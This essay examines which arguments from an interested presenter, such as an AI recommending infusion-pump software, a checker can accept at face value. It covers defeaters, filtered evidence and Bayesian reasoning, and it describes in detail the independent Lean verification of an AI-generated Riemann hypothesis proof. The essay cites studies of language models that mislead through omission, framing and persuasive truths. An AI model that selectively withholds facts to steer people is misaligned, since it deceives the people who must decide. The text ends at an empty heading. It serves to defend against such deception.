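# Proofs and Defeasible Arguments from an Interested Source: What Can Be Accepted at Face Value

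## Deductive and defeasible arguments, and what it means for evidence to be selected

In a deductive argument, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A defeasible argument supports its conclusion, but further truths can remove that support. The difference matters most when someone else chose what to include in the argument and may have a stake in its conclusion.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to install new control software on its infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. An AI system that knows far more about the software than anyone at the hospital offers two arguments for installing it. One is a formal proof that the program never commands a rate above the limit a nurse has entered, written so that a computer can check every step. The other is a list of forty true, sourced facts about trials that went well, hospitals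 that like the product, and faults that engineers fixed within days. The AI's training or instructions may bias it towards recommending installation. The hospital's engineer could not have produced either argument and has to decide what to believe.

Here the AI is the presenter and the engineer is the checker, though a person or a program could fill either role. Accepting an argument at face value means believing its conclusion because of what the presenter showed, without trusting it less because of who showed it or why. The thesis to test is that the checker can accept the proof this way but not the list. A deductive proof that passes a sound check supports its conclusion regardless of who chose it or why, but true facts that the presenter left out could undermine the list's support for its conclusion.

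### Why further premises cannot cancel a valid conclusion

An argument is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Hempel (1962) gives an example in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*. All sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow, and this crystal of rock salt is a sodium salt, so it turns the flame yellow. If both premises are true, the crystal cannot also have a property that always goes with a flame of another colour, because the flame would then be both yellow and not yellow.

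Logicians call the general property monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* states that if a set of premises Γ entails p, then Γ together with any further set Δ also entails p. Adding premises to a valid argument therefore cannot make it invalid.

The philosopher Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* offers a way to see why adding a premise cannot undo an entailment. Each possibility is a complete way the world could be, as far as some simple language can describe it, and the range of a sentence is the set of possibilities in which it is true. Premises entail a conclusion when their joint range lies inside the conclusion's range. Adding a premise can only remove possibilities from the joint range, so those that remain are still inside the conclusion's range.

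Evidence that falls short of entailment has a range that lies partly inside the conclusion's and partly outside. To measure how much support it gives, Carnap assigns each possibility a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and defines

c(h, e) = m(e · h) / m(e)

where h is the hypothesis, e the evidence, and m the total weight of the possibilities in which a sentence is true. A value of 3/4 means that, by weight, a quarter of what the evidence leaves open is possibilities in which h is false. A further fact may strike out mostly that quarter, or mostly the rest, so support can go up or down.

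### Defeaters

Most everyday reasoning is of this partial sort. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of a wall that looks grey, which is a good reason to think that it is grey. Someone who then learns that the light is dim, so that a white wall could look grey, should take back the conclusion but can keep the premise, since the wall did look grey. New information can force a person to give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument while keeping every premise. Pollock uses this to distinguish defeasible arguments from deductive ones, in which anyone who gives up the conclusion has to give up a premise too.

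Information that does this is a defeater, and Pollock distinguishes two sorts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. An undercutting defeater removes the reason's support for the conclusion without giving any reason to think the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line. The superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may well be red, but their looking red no longer gives the visitor a reason to think so.

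The hospital's list could be missing either kind of defeater. A log of a pump that overdosed a patient would be a rebutting defeater. A record showing that every successful trial took place at a hospital where the manufacturer's own staff ran the pumps would be an undercutting defeater. The trial results would still be accurate, but they would be a poor guide to what happens on an ordinary ward. An undercutting defeater is probably easier to overlook, because a checker looking for evidence that the pump is dangerous would not find it.

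Defeaters can themselves have defeaters, so a presenter's omission of one matters only if it would still stand once all the other facts were in. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, which rebuts the earlier conclusion that they are. Simon, who is very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts the report and restores the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case. A man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom did steal it, but Tom's mother has claimed that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. If the witness learns only of her claim, he should no longer be sure what he saw. If he also learns that she is a compulsive liar and that the twin does not exist, he can return to his first belief. A presenter who never mentioned Mrs Grabit would therefore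 have done the witness no harm.

A defeater can undermine a belief even if the believer never learns of it. In a case from Alvin Goldman, which the same encyclopedia discusses, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. His belief that he sees a barn is true and reasonable. Many philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because one fact about the town would take away his justification if he learned it. A checker whose presenter has withheld a sound defeater is in much the same position. The reasoning contains no mistake, so even a careful review of it would find none.

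### The requirement of total evidence

Hempel showed how serious this vulnerability is with the example of John Jones, a patient who has a streptococcus infection and has received penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so it is almost certain that Jones will recover quickly. But his case also belongs to a class P\*, which consists of his own case and all the rare cases in which penicillin did not bring a quick recovery. Almost every case in P\* failed to clear up quickly, so it is almost certain that Jones will not recover quickly. Both arguments have true premises and the same form.

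P\* looks like a cheat because its definition mentions Jones, so Hempel built a second version that replaces Jones with a list of measurements (age, height, weight, blood pressure and so on) exact enough that hardly any other patient shares them. The result is the same, and ordinary classes also produce it, though less dramatically. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) considers a man whose age falls both between fifty and sixty and between fifty-five and sixty-five. The two age ranges give him different chances of living another fifteen years.

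Carnap's picture shows what a well-informed presenter could do with this. Say the evidence so far leaves open 100 equally weighted possibilities, and the conclusion is true in 90 of them, so that support stands at 90 per cent. Suppose the conclusion is in fact true. A presenter who knows which possibility is the actual one can truthfully report that it is among a certain eleven: itself and the ten in which the conclusion fails. Support drops to 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. Had the conclusion been false, the presenter could have truthfully named the actual possibility along with the ninety in which the conclusion holds, and support would have risen to 90 in 91, about 99 per cent. So a presenter who knows the answer and never states a falsehood can push a checker who counts in this way towards the wrong answer in either case. (A checker who also asks how the presenter picks its reports will count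 differently.)

Hempel replies that the two arguments about Jones do not contradict each other. "Almost certain" describes a relation between a conclusion and particular premises, so each argument can be right about its own premises. The practical problem remains, because the premises of both penicillin arguments are true. If two deductive arguments reached opposite conclusions, at least one premise would have to be false, and the checker could look for it.

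When Hempel first noticed the puzzle in 1945, he asked Carnap, who replied by letter that it came from violating what Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. Under this rule, anyone who applies inductive reasoning should base their degree of belief on all the evidence available to them. They may ignore part of it, e₂, only if it makes no difference, that is, if c(h, e₁ · e₂) = c(h, e₁). A consistent body of evidence cannot make both a statement and its denial highly probable, since the two probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of the arguments about Jones must violate the requirement. Hempel adds that it would not be rational to base a decision on evidence one knew to be "selectively biased".

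Hempel observes that a valid deduction satisfies the requirement automatically. The probability of the conclusion given the premises is 1, and it stays at 1 whatever else the checker learns. The checker therefore does not need to ask what else is known, as they must with every defeasible argument. An engineer who has a valid proof from true premises gains nothing by wondering which other facts the presenter had available, or why it chose this proof over another.

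Proof may suit a distrusted presenter because it developed in debates where neither side could take the other's word for anything. In *Deductive proofs*, the philosopher Dutilh Novaes argues that deduction grew out of a kind of debate in which one side tried to establish a conclusion and the other tried to block it. On this account, the opponent's role became part of the method over time, so that every step has to be immune to counterexamples before anyone objects.

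The immunity does not cover the premises. Suppes proved that if each of n premises has a probability of at least 1 − ε, a conclusion that follows from all of them together has a probability of at least 1 − nε, and in general no better guarantee is possible. Twenty premises with a probability of 99 per cent each therefore guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 80 per cent. Omitted evidence can also weaken the support for a premise. Suppose the pump proof assumes that the flow sensor reads correctly, and the engineer believes this because of the sensor's good record. A withheld report of faulty sensors would remove the reason for the premise. The proof would still be valid, but much less useful to the hospital.

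Suppes was also suspicious of the requirement of total evidence. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing everything they know, and he found it odd that inductive logic should need a sweeping principle that deductive logic does without. His remedy is to keep track of which facts each probability depends on. The man's chances given one age bracket and his chances given the other are then two separate numbers, and there is no paradox. This seems right as logic, but a hospital with one decision to make cannot act on two numbers, and someone who knows that both brackets apply would be wrong to use only one.

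The rule has a more awkward gap for a checker. It covers the evidence available to them, and the presenter strongly influences what that is. The engineer could follow the rule exactly by weighing all forty facts along with everything else she knows, but that includes knowing that the forty facts did not reach her at random. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when a process connected to the conclusion chooses what the checker sees. Courts face a similar problem. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, noted that a judge must decide on an incomplete set of facts, those the two parties put forward. But a judge hears two parties with opposed interests, while the engineer hears only one party.

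A presenter can also be selective without withholding any data. In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, Hempel (1981) imagines someone who measures the length of a silver bar at several temperatures and plots the results. Many different curves pass through all the points but give different lengths for every temperature in between. A presenter could report every measurement but draw only one curve and not mention the others.

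### Fabrication and omission

A presenter can mislead by stating falsehoods or by leaving out truths. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, calls these fabrication and omission. It adds a third mechanism, pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis.

American securities law draws a similar line. SCOTUSblog explains that the main anti-fraud rule forbids false statements and, separately, forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes what was said misleading. In a 2024 ruling, the Supreme Court distinguished such half-truths from pure silence. Justice Sotomayor, as Mondaq (2024) reports, compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling them that he had dessert. A list of forty favourable facts that omits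 the overdose log is likewise a half-truth.

Fabrication is easier to detect than omission. The engineer can find a false fact by checking all forty sources, but checking them won't reveal a forty-first fact that the presenter left out. Omission is also harder to test for in language models. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and found that all of them tested for fabrication but only 18 per cent tested for omission, partly because a test for omission has to specify what the model should have mentioned. So it makes sense to assume that the presenter is completely truthful and ask how much damage omission alone can do.

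Current models do not always omit inconvenient facts when they have a motive to. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. They ran each of 160 scenarios twice, once with neutral instructions and once with an institution's goal, such as getting more people to enrol. The goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. Even in the most affected model, Llama 3.1 8B, the balance shifted towards the favourable side by the equivalent of about one fact in every eleven scenarios, and in GPT-5.4 it did not shift at all. But in all 12 configurations, favourable facts tended to move earlier and the wording leaned towards the goal, as when a cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

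A checker who has all six facts can restore their order and remove the word "just". But six short facts fit easily in a summary, so the models had little need to drop any. An AI that selects forty facts about a pump from several thousand has to leave out nearly all of them, whatever its aims.

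## Step one: ask whether anything left out could undo the argument

In the earlier example with 100 possibilities, a truthful presenter misled a checker who counted only the possibilities the report left open. Suppose the checker also knows that this presenter always names the actual possibility together with every one that points the wrong way. The presenter then names eleven possibilities only when the conclusion is true and ninety-one only when it is false, so the checker can become certain of the right answer from the same report.

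A report gives the checker both the fact it states and the fact that the presenter chose to state it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that the checker has to use both. Someone who hears "the fourth flip came up heads" should consider only the possible worlds in which a speaker with the same habits would have said so, rather than all the worlds in which that flip landed heads.

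### Updating on what the presenter showed

Let H be the conclusion and E whatever the presenter shows. Bayes' theorem gives the odds on H after the presenter has shown E:

P(H | shows E) / P(not-H | shows E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(shows E | H) / P(shows E | not-H)

The checker starts from the prior odds, P(H) / P(not-H), and multiplies them by how many times more likely the presenter was to show E if H is true than if H is false. Both likelihoods depend on the reporting rule, which determines which truths the presenter shows in each possible situation. For example, a seller is almost as likely to quote one glowing review for a bad product as for a good one, since most bad products please someone. The ratio is then close to 1, so even a genuine quotation is very weak evidence that the product is good.

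Now suppose that E entails H, as a valid proof with true premises entails its conclusion. Then E is false whenever H is false, and a presenter cannot show E in those cases to a checker who is able to confirm it. P(shows E | not-H) is therefore zero whatever the presenter's motive or reporting rule, and the probability of H given that E is shown is 1. The motive still affects P(shows E | H), which is how often the presenter produces the proof when H is true, but any positive value gives the same result.

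Here, to "confirm" a proof must mean checking it well enough that no faulty proof would pass. If one could pass, P(shows E | not-H) would no longer be zero, and a presenter with a motive would have reason to look for one.

The arguments that hold up under every truthful reporting rule are exactly the deductive ones, in which the evidence E entails the conclusion H. Suppose instead that there is some chance that E is true and H is false. A presenter could then adopt the rule of showing E only when E is true and H is false. Everything the presenter said would be true, but a checker who knew the rule would have to conclude from E that H is false.

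### The same three flips under different rules

Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times, and a presenter who never lies reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin is biased toward heads could be almost anything, depending on how the presenter chose which flips to report.

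Suppose the presenter decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9, however they landed. The chance that all three are heads is (2/3)³ = 8/27 for the heads-biased coin and (1/3)³ = 1/27 for the tails-biased one. The odds are 8:1 in favour of the heads-biased coin, a probability of 89 per cent. The checker would have reached the same figure by watching those three flips.

Suppose instead that the presenter names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three, and otherwise keeps quiet. There are 120 ways to choose three flips out of ten, and by symmetry the presenter is equally likely to name any of them. The chance of this particular report is therefore 1/120 of the chance of getting at least three heads. The chance of getting fewer than three is

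- heads-biased coin: (1 + 20 + 180) / 3¹⁰ = 201 / 59,049
- tails-biased coin: (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520) / 3¹⁰ = 17,664 / 59,049

where the three numbers in each bracket are for no heads, one head and two heads. Subtracting from 1 gives 58,848 / 59,049 and 41,385 / 59,049 for at least three heads. The 1/120 cancels, and the odds are 58,848 : 41,385, or about 1.4:1, a probability of 59 per cent. Either coin would probably have supplied three heads to talk about, so hearing about three of them means little.

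Finally, suppose the presenter reports every head, so the other seven flips were tails. The chance of that exact sequence is (2/3)³ × (1/3)⁷ = 8 / 59,049 for the heads-biased coin and (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁷ = 128 / 59,049 for the tails-biased one. The odds that the coin is heads-biased are now 1:16, a probability of about 6 per cent.

The words are the same and true under each of these rules. But suppose the conclusion is "at least three of the ten flips landed heads" instead of "the coin is heads-biased". If there had been fewer than three heads, no truthful presenter could have named three, so the likelihood in the denominator of the ratio is zero under every rule. The checker can be certain of the conclusion without knowing how the presenter chose which flips to name.

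Truthfulness sets some limits even on the uncertain conclusion. A sequence with k heads multiplies the odds on the heads-biased coin by 2 to the power 2k − 10, and the true sequence has between three and ten heads. No truthful rule can therefore produce odds outside the range from 1:16 to 1024:1, which is far too wide to help anyone decide.

### When the bare fact is enough

People often update on the bare fact, as if the presenter's choice did not matter. This gives the correct answer exactly when the presenter was equally likely to report the fact in every possible world where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern discuss it in *Updating Probabilities*. The presenter who committed to flips 4, 6 and 9 meets the condition, because the chance of reporting three heads there is 1 whenever they are heads. The presenter who picks three heads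 at random does not meet it, because the chance of naming flips 4, 6 and 9 is 1 if they are the only heads in the sequence but 1 in 120 if there are ten heads.

Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition seldom holds when the possible reports overlap. In one of their examples, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully says b. If a updates only on the fact that b will die, his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. That is right only if the jailer always says b when both b and c are to die. But under that rule, if the jailer had said c, a would be certain to die, while updating only on the fact that c will die would again give 1/2. So this way of updating can't be right for both answers, whatever rule the jailer follows.

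The condition is guaranteed to hold only when the possible reports never overlap, as when a presenter has to announce the result of one agreed test. Otherwise the checker has to assume it. Gill, van der Laan and Robins showed, as Grünwald and Halpern describe, that the checker can never test this assumption from the reports alone, because any pattern of reports is compatible with a presenter who satisfies the condition, if one allows that some of the situations the checker thought possible never occur. Even a checker with a thousand reports from the same source therefore needs some outside information about how the source chose them.

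*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) offers a cautious alternative for a checker who does not know the rule. It treats the problem as a game against a quizmaster who controls the reporting and looks for the probabilities that do best in the worst case.

### How large the discount should be

The disagreement in this literature is mostly about a character Yudkowsky calls the clever arguer. The owner of a sealed box hires him to persuade buyers that it contains a diamond. He may state only truths, but he chooses which ones. He might say, for example, that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. He would have argued just as hard for a rival's box if the rival had paid more, so his conclusion is no evidence of where the diamond is.

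Yudkowsky still counts the blue stamp as evidence, so buyers should not ignore the arguer who points it out. Otherwise people could dismiss any unwelcome argument by saying it was filtered. People who already know a subject well have usually heard their own side's best points, so an opponent's one-sided case gives them no reason to imagine further points in their favour. Someone who first hears about a subject from one side only, like the hospital's engineer with the list of forty facts, has much more reason to worry about what was left out.

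In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, readers argued about how the buyer's belief should change while the arguer is still talking. One reader thought the buyer should start out sceptical, to make up for the bias to come. Yudkowsky replied that belief should start at even odds, rise with each point, and then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping means there was nothing more to say. The coin example makes this easy to calculate if the presenter names heads one at a time, in random order, until there are none left.

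| Heads named so far | Odds on the heads-biased coin while more may come | Odds once the presenter has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02:1 | 1:256 |
| 3 | 1.4:1 | 1:16 |
| 5 | 4.3:1 | 1:1 |
| 7 | 28:1 | 16:1 |

Evenly balanced evidence would look like five heads out of ten, so a presenter who reports five heads and stops leaves the checker at even odds. Another commenter, who signed as g, gave the general method, which is to compare the case with the one a skilled arguer could have made from balanced evidence, then raise belief if the case is better and lower it if it is worse. Forty facts about the pump may therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many such facts an AI with access to several thousand records could have found for a mediocre product.

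In a reply titled *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) observes that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly. If so, P(shows a convincing case | H) is larger than P(shows a convincing case | not-H), and the case is some evidence for H even when the arguer chose the conclusion first. This is correct, but how hard it is to argue for false claims remains a question for experiments.

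Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come close to measuring it. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-checking model rated 91 per cent of the theories false. They then discussed their theory with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for or against it. When the model was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against, so the truth had no clear advantage. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, the model still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

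The accuracy instruction also made the model fail at the task in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. That supports dkl9's point that truthful presenters find false claims harder to defend. But people's belief in mostly false theories still rose. The roughly 6 per cent of the model's claims that were still false may explain some of that rise, though Costello and colleagues found that even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by about 5 points. They attribute this to selective emphasis and missing context. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, and a more capable presenter could probably select more persuasive truths.

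### When the checker does not know the rule

Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, is concerned with mistakes about selection rather than selection itself. A checker who knows the reporting rule can correct for it and will not be misled on average, but one who has the rule wrong can arrive at a probability of 89 per cent when the right answer is 6 per cent, as in the earlier coin example. The danger grows with the amount of material. Davis imagines flipping a coin ten thousand times when it lands heads 99 per cent of the time. About a hundred flips will be tails, and a selective reporter can talk about those. If the checker mistakes three of them for a fair sample, the odds in favour of a coin with the opposite bias are 99³, or nearly a million to one.

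More reporters help only if their filters differ. If only one person leaves out tails, her reports will stand out, but if the same social pressure leads everyone to leave them out, hers will look like the rest. Davis suggests that people who have to filter should at least say how they do it, so that readers can correct for it.

A checker will often be unsure which rule the presenter used to choose what to report, and then has to average over the possible rules. Suppose it is equally likely that the presenter drew three positions at random before the flips and reported whatever landed there, or that it reports every head. The chance of hearing about heads on 4, 6 and 9, and nothing else, is then almost the same for both coins, and the odds are about 1.05:1. The report would be good evidence under the first rule and strong counter-evidence under the second, so it is almost no evidence to a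 checker who cannot tell which rule produced it.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models what happens when the presenter chooses its rule strategically and the checker expects it to. A presenter with a large dataset can drop any observations it likes before showing the rest. If the checker knows how much data there was, it can see that some is missing, and every attempt to mislead fails. If the checker doesn't know, presenters with plenty of data and bad news trim it until it looks like a smaller dataset with good news. Checkers respond with suspicion, which hurts honest presenters who really do have a small dataset with good news.

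Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, add that suspicion should depend on what the sender still has to gain. They call the belief a receiver would hold if nothing were hidden the naive belief. In their example, a receiver does what the sender most wants once the probability of a good state passes 2/3, and something less valuable to the sender between 1/3 and 2/3. If the sender's public experiment leaves the naive belief at 3/4, the sender would gain nothing from more good news, so its silence is not suspicious. If the naive belief is 1/2, a further private experiment could persuade the receiver to do what the sender most wants, so the receiver has to consider whether the sender ran one and hid the result. Some defeasible evidence is therefore partly protected against selection, but only if the receiver has understood the sender's incentives correctly.

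### Selected proofs, and the cost of the full calculation

Proofs can mislead too when people treat them as evidence for something they do not prove. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a mathematician whose degrees of belief come from a computer program and who updates by Bayes' theorem on each theorem that someone shows them. For any unsettled statement φ, there is always some theorem T that the mathematician thinks has at most an even chance of being true if φ is true, because no program can separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones. The presenter proves "if φ, then T". This sentence is automatically true if φ is false, but the mathematician gave it at most an even chance if φ is true, so learning it cuts the odds on φ by at least half.

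The presenter can repeat this indefinitely, and can raise the odds instead by reversing the method. Each theorem is true, and the mathematician is right to believe it. The presenter controls only the mathematician's belief in φ, which none of the proofs establishes. Similarly, a series of sound proofs about the pump's software could mislead the engineer about a property that none of them covers.

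In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski describes Sam Eisenstat's way of limiting the damage. The mathematician imagines nature drawing statements at random, skipping any that contradict earlier draws, and treats each new proof as the next draw. It updates on which statement was drawn and when, not on the theorem alone. φ could always be the next draw, so its probability can never fall below the chance of that draw, and it has a similar upper limit. These limits may be far apart, but they stop the presenter from pushing belief in φ arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

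Eisenstat's mathematician assumes that the proofs are chosen in one simple way. Demski argued in 2020, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, that no program can compute the beliefs of a checker who keeps a more open mind about the speaker. This checker trusts the speaker never to state a falsehood, and gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a program could generate. The checker also never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. One possible speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic. After hearing enough of them, the checker may think it more likely than not that the speaker will recite them all. The checker must then already give every theorem a probability above one half, and its negation a probability below one half. A program that computed these beliefs would separate the provable statements from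 the refutable ones, which is impossible.

The obstacle remains even if the speaker is simple enough to predict. No computable method meets all of Demski's conditions for every truthful speaker, so a checker can only approximately follow the advice to "work out why they told you that". A checker can still solve the coin problem, because there are few possible reports and the sums are short. Someone with a confirmed proof doesn't need to calculate why the speaker offered it.

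### Sorting the argument

Before estimating any discount, the checker should ask whether any true addition could overturn the conclusion. One way to answer is to try to describe a situation in which everything shown is true and the conclusion is false. This takes a few seconds for the list of forty facts, because all forty could be true of a pump that overdosed a patient last month.

When the presenter knows far more than the checker, the checker's failure to think of a situation that would undo the argument proves little. The engineer might never have thought of a trial in which the manufacturer's own staff ran the pumps. It makes sense to treat an argument as defeasible until the presenter supplies steps that the checker can confirm and that rule out every such situation.

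Whether an omission could undo an argument depends on both the evidence and the conclusion drawn from it. Three reported heads prove that there were at least three heads, but not that the coin is biased. Once the engineer has confirmed the forty facts, she can accept at face value that those trials went well. Doubt arises only when she draws a conclusion about her own wards. Similarly, if the proof is sound, nothing the AI left out could show that the program commands a rate above the nurse's limit. But if the AI then concludes that the hospital will have fewer overdoses, it adds a defeasible step, which facts about how often nurses enter the wrong limit could overturn.

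## Checking a formal proof from a source one does not trust

The case for accepting a proof at face value assumes that the checker can tell valid proofs from faulty ones. The hospital's engineer could read the AI's proof about the pump, but if it runs to thousands of lines she will probably miss something. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software that does the checking for her. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in the software's language, and a small program within the software, called the kernel, checks whether every step follows. The theorem as written in that language is called the formal statement.

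### Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs

In Lean, a proof is an object that the kernel can take apart. Suppose f is a proof of "if A, then B" and a is a proof of A. Lean treats f as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and writes the resulting proof of B as f a. To check f a, the kernel works out what f and a each prove. It accepts f a as a proof of B if a proves A, and rejects the whole object if a proves anything else, even something very similar. Both f and a usually consist of smaller proofs joined in the same way, so the kernel works down through them until it reaches definitions and axioms.

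None of this depends on how anyone found f and a. They could come from a mathematician, a tactic (a program that fills in routine steps), or an AI after many failed attempts. If the search produces a bad object, the kernel should reject it. Naskrecki, in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, sums this up as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". The criterion comes from the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who wanted proof assistants to produce proofs that a simple, separate program could check.

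George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the same division of labour to running software from an unknown sender. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only certain parts of memory, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient then works out from the program and the policy exactly what statement needs proving, and checks the attached proof against that statement. The sender does the hard work of finding the proof, while the recipient's check is quick and mechanical and doesn't require knowing who the sender is. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

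For a long time, formal proofs took too much work for most presenters to offer them. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. An AI can now quickly supply a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so whether to accept it depends entirely on the mechanical check.

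### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

The phrase "checked in Lean" means little until someone other than the presenter has done the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that a month later nobody had run all the necessary tests on many of them. The post presents the tests as four questions about any AI-generated proof.

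A much bigger case followed eight days after that post. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof only as Lean code. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, or separate files. Anthropic stood to gain if people believed the proof.

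The first step was to compile the code, which makes Lean turn the text into proof objects and pass them to the kernel. At MIT, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules had compiled without an error by 16:43 UTC that day.

Compiling a stranger's Lean code is risky because the files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile one could delete files or interfere with the kernel while it works. Compiling can also require a very large computer. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the Fermat proof, but the code soon ran out of memory in the author's sandbox, an isolated part of the machine. Anthropic then gave the author temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A checker who has to borrow the presenter's computer is trusting the presenter again.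 By contrast, dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof themselves.

A theorem can compile because its author assumed it. Lean lets authors declare axioms, and it accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. The second check therefore lists every assumption the proof depends on. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. Under these axioms, roughly, equivalent statements count as equal, one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one can merge objects that are equivalent in some chosen respect.

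A presenter could also prove a different theorem from the one the code appears to state. For example, a line that appears to state the Riemann hypothesis would be worthless if the presenter had changed the definition of the zeta function a million lines earlier. A tool called comparator guards against this. The checker writes a short file, the challenge, which contains the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator then checks whether the presenter's code proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, giving "unaligned AI" as an example, and tells users to write the challenge in a trusted environment. Necula's recipient took the same precaution by working out for itself what needed proving.

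For the Riemann hypothesis, a suitable statement already existed in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies. A second comparison tool, written independently of comparator, matched Alpöge's five main theorems to the challenge. (Whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean is a question that no kernel can answer.)

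For the last check, Lean writes the proof objects out to a plain data file, which in this case took up 62 gigabytes. The file contains no programs to run, so it can't interfere with the computer that reads it, and kernels by other programmers can check it from scratch. Some can also read the compiled modules directly. Sutherland had these results by the evening of 20 November:

| Kernel | Language | What it checked | Result |
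|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | C++ | all 175,187 modules | accepted all by about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Rust | the exported proof | accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | the exported proof | accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | all 175,187 modules | accepted all by about 21:55 |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed once Sutherland raised it. The slightly older copy of con-leche that shipped with Lean stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because it did not support one kind of definition in it. Both failures caused delays, but neither could have let a false proof through.

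Rubinstein (2026), of the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate run of the compilation, the axiom list, Lean's kernel and nanoda produced no errors. On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), everyone who had compiled the code obtained the same export, and several more third-party kernels had accepted it.

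The whole process took about a day, and nobody needed to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before most of them could explain why. Three days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of only 76,000 lines. Comparator ran six kernels on it at Waterloo, and all six accepted it within five hours.

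Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks, which might make a reader suspicious. But Chris Bailey, an outside programmer, wrote nanoda, and the logician Mario Carneiro began lean4lean long before the proof existed. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and run a kernel on it without using Claude.

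### A false proof that two kernels accepted

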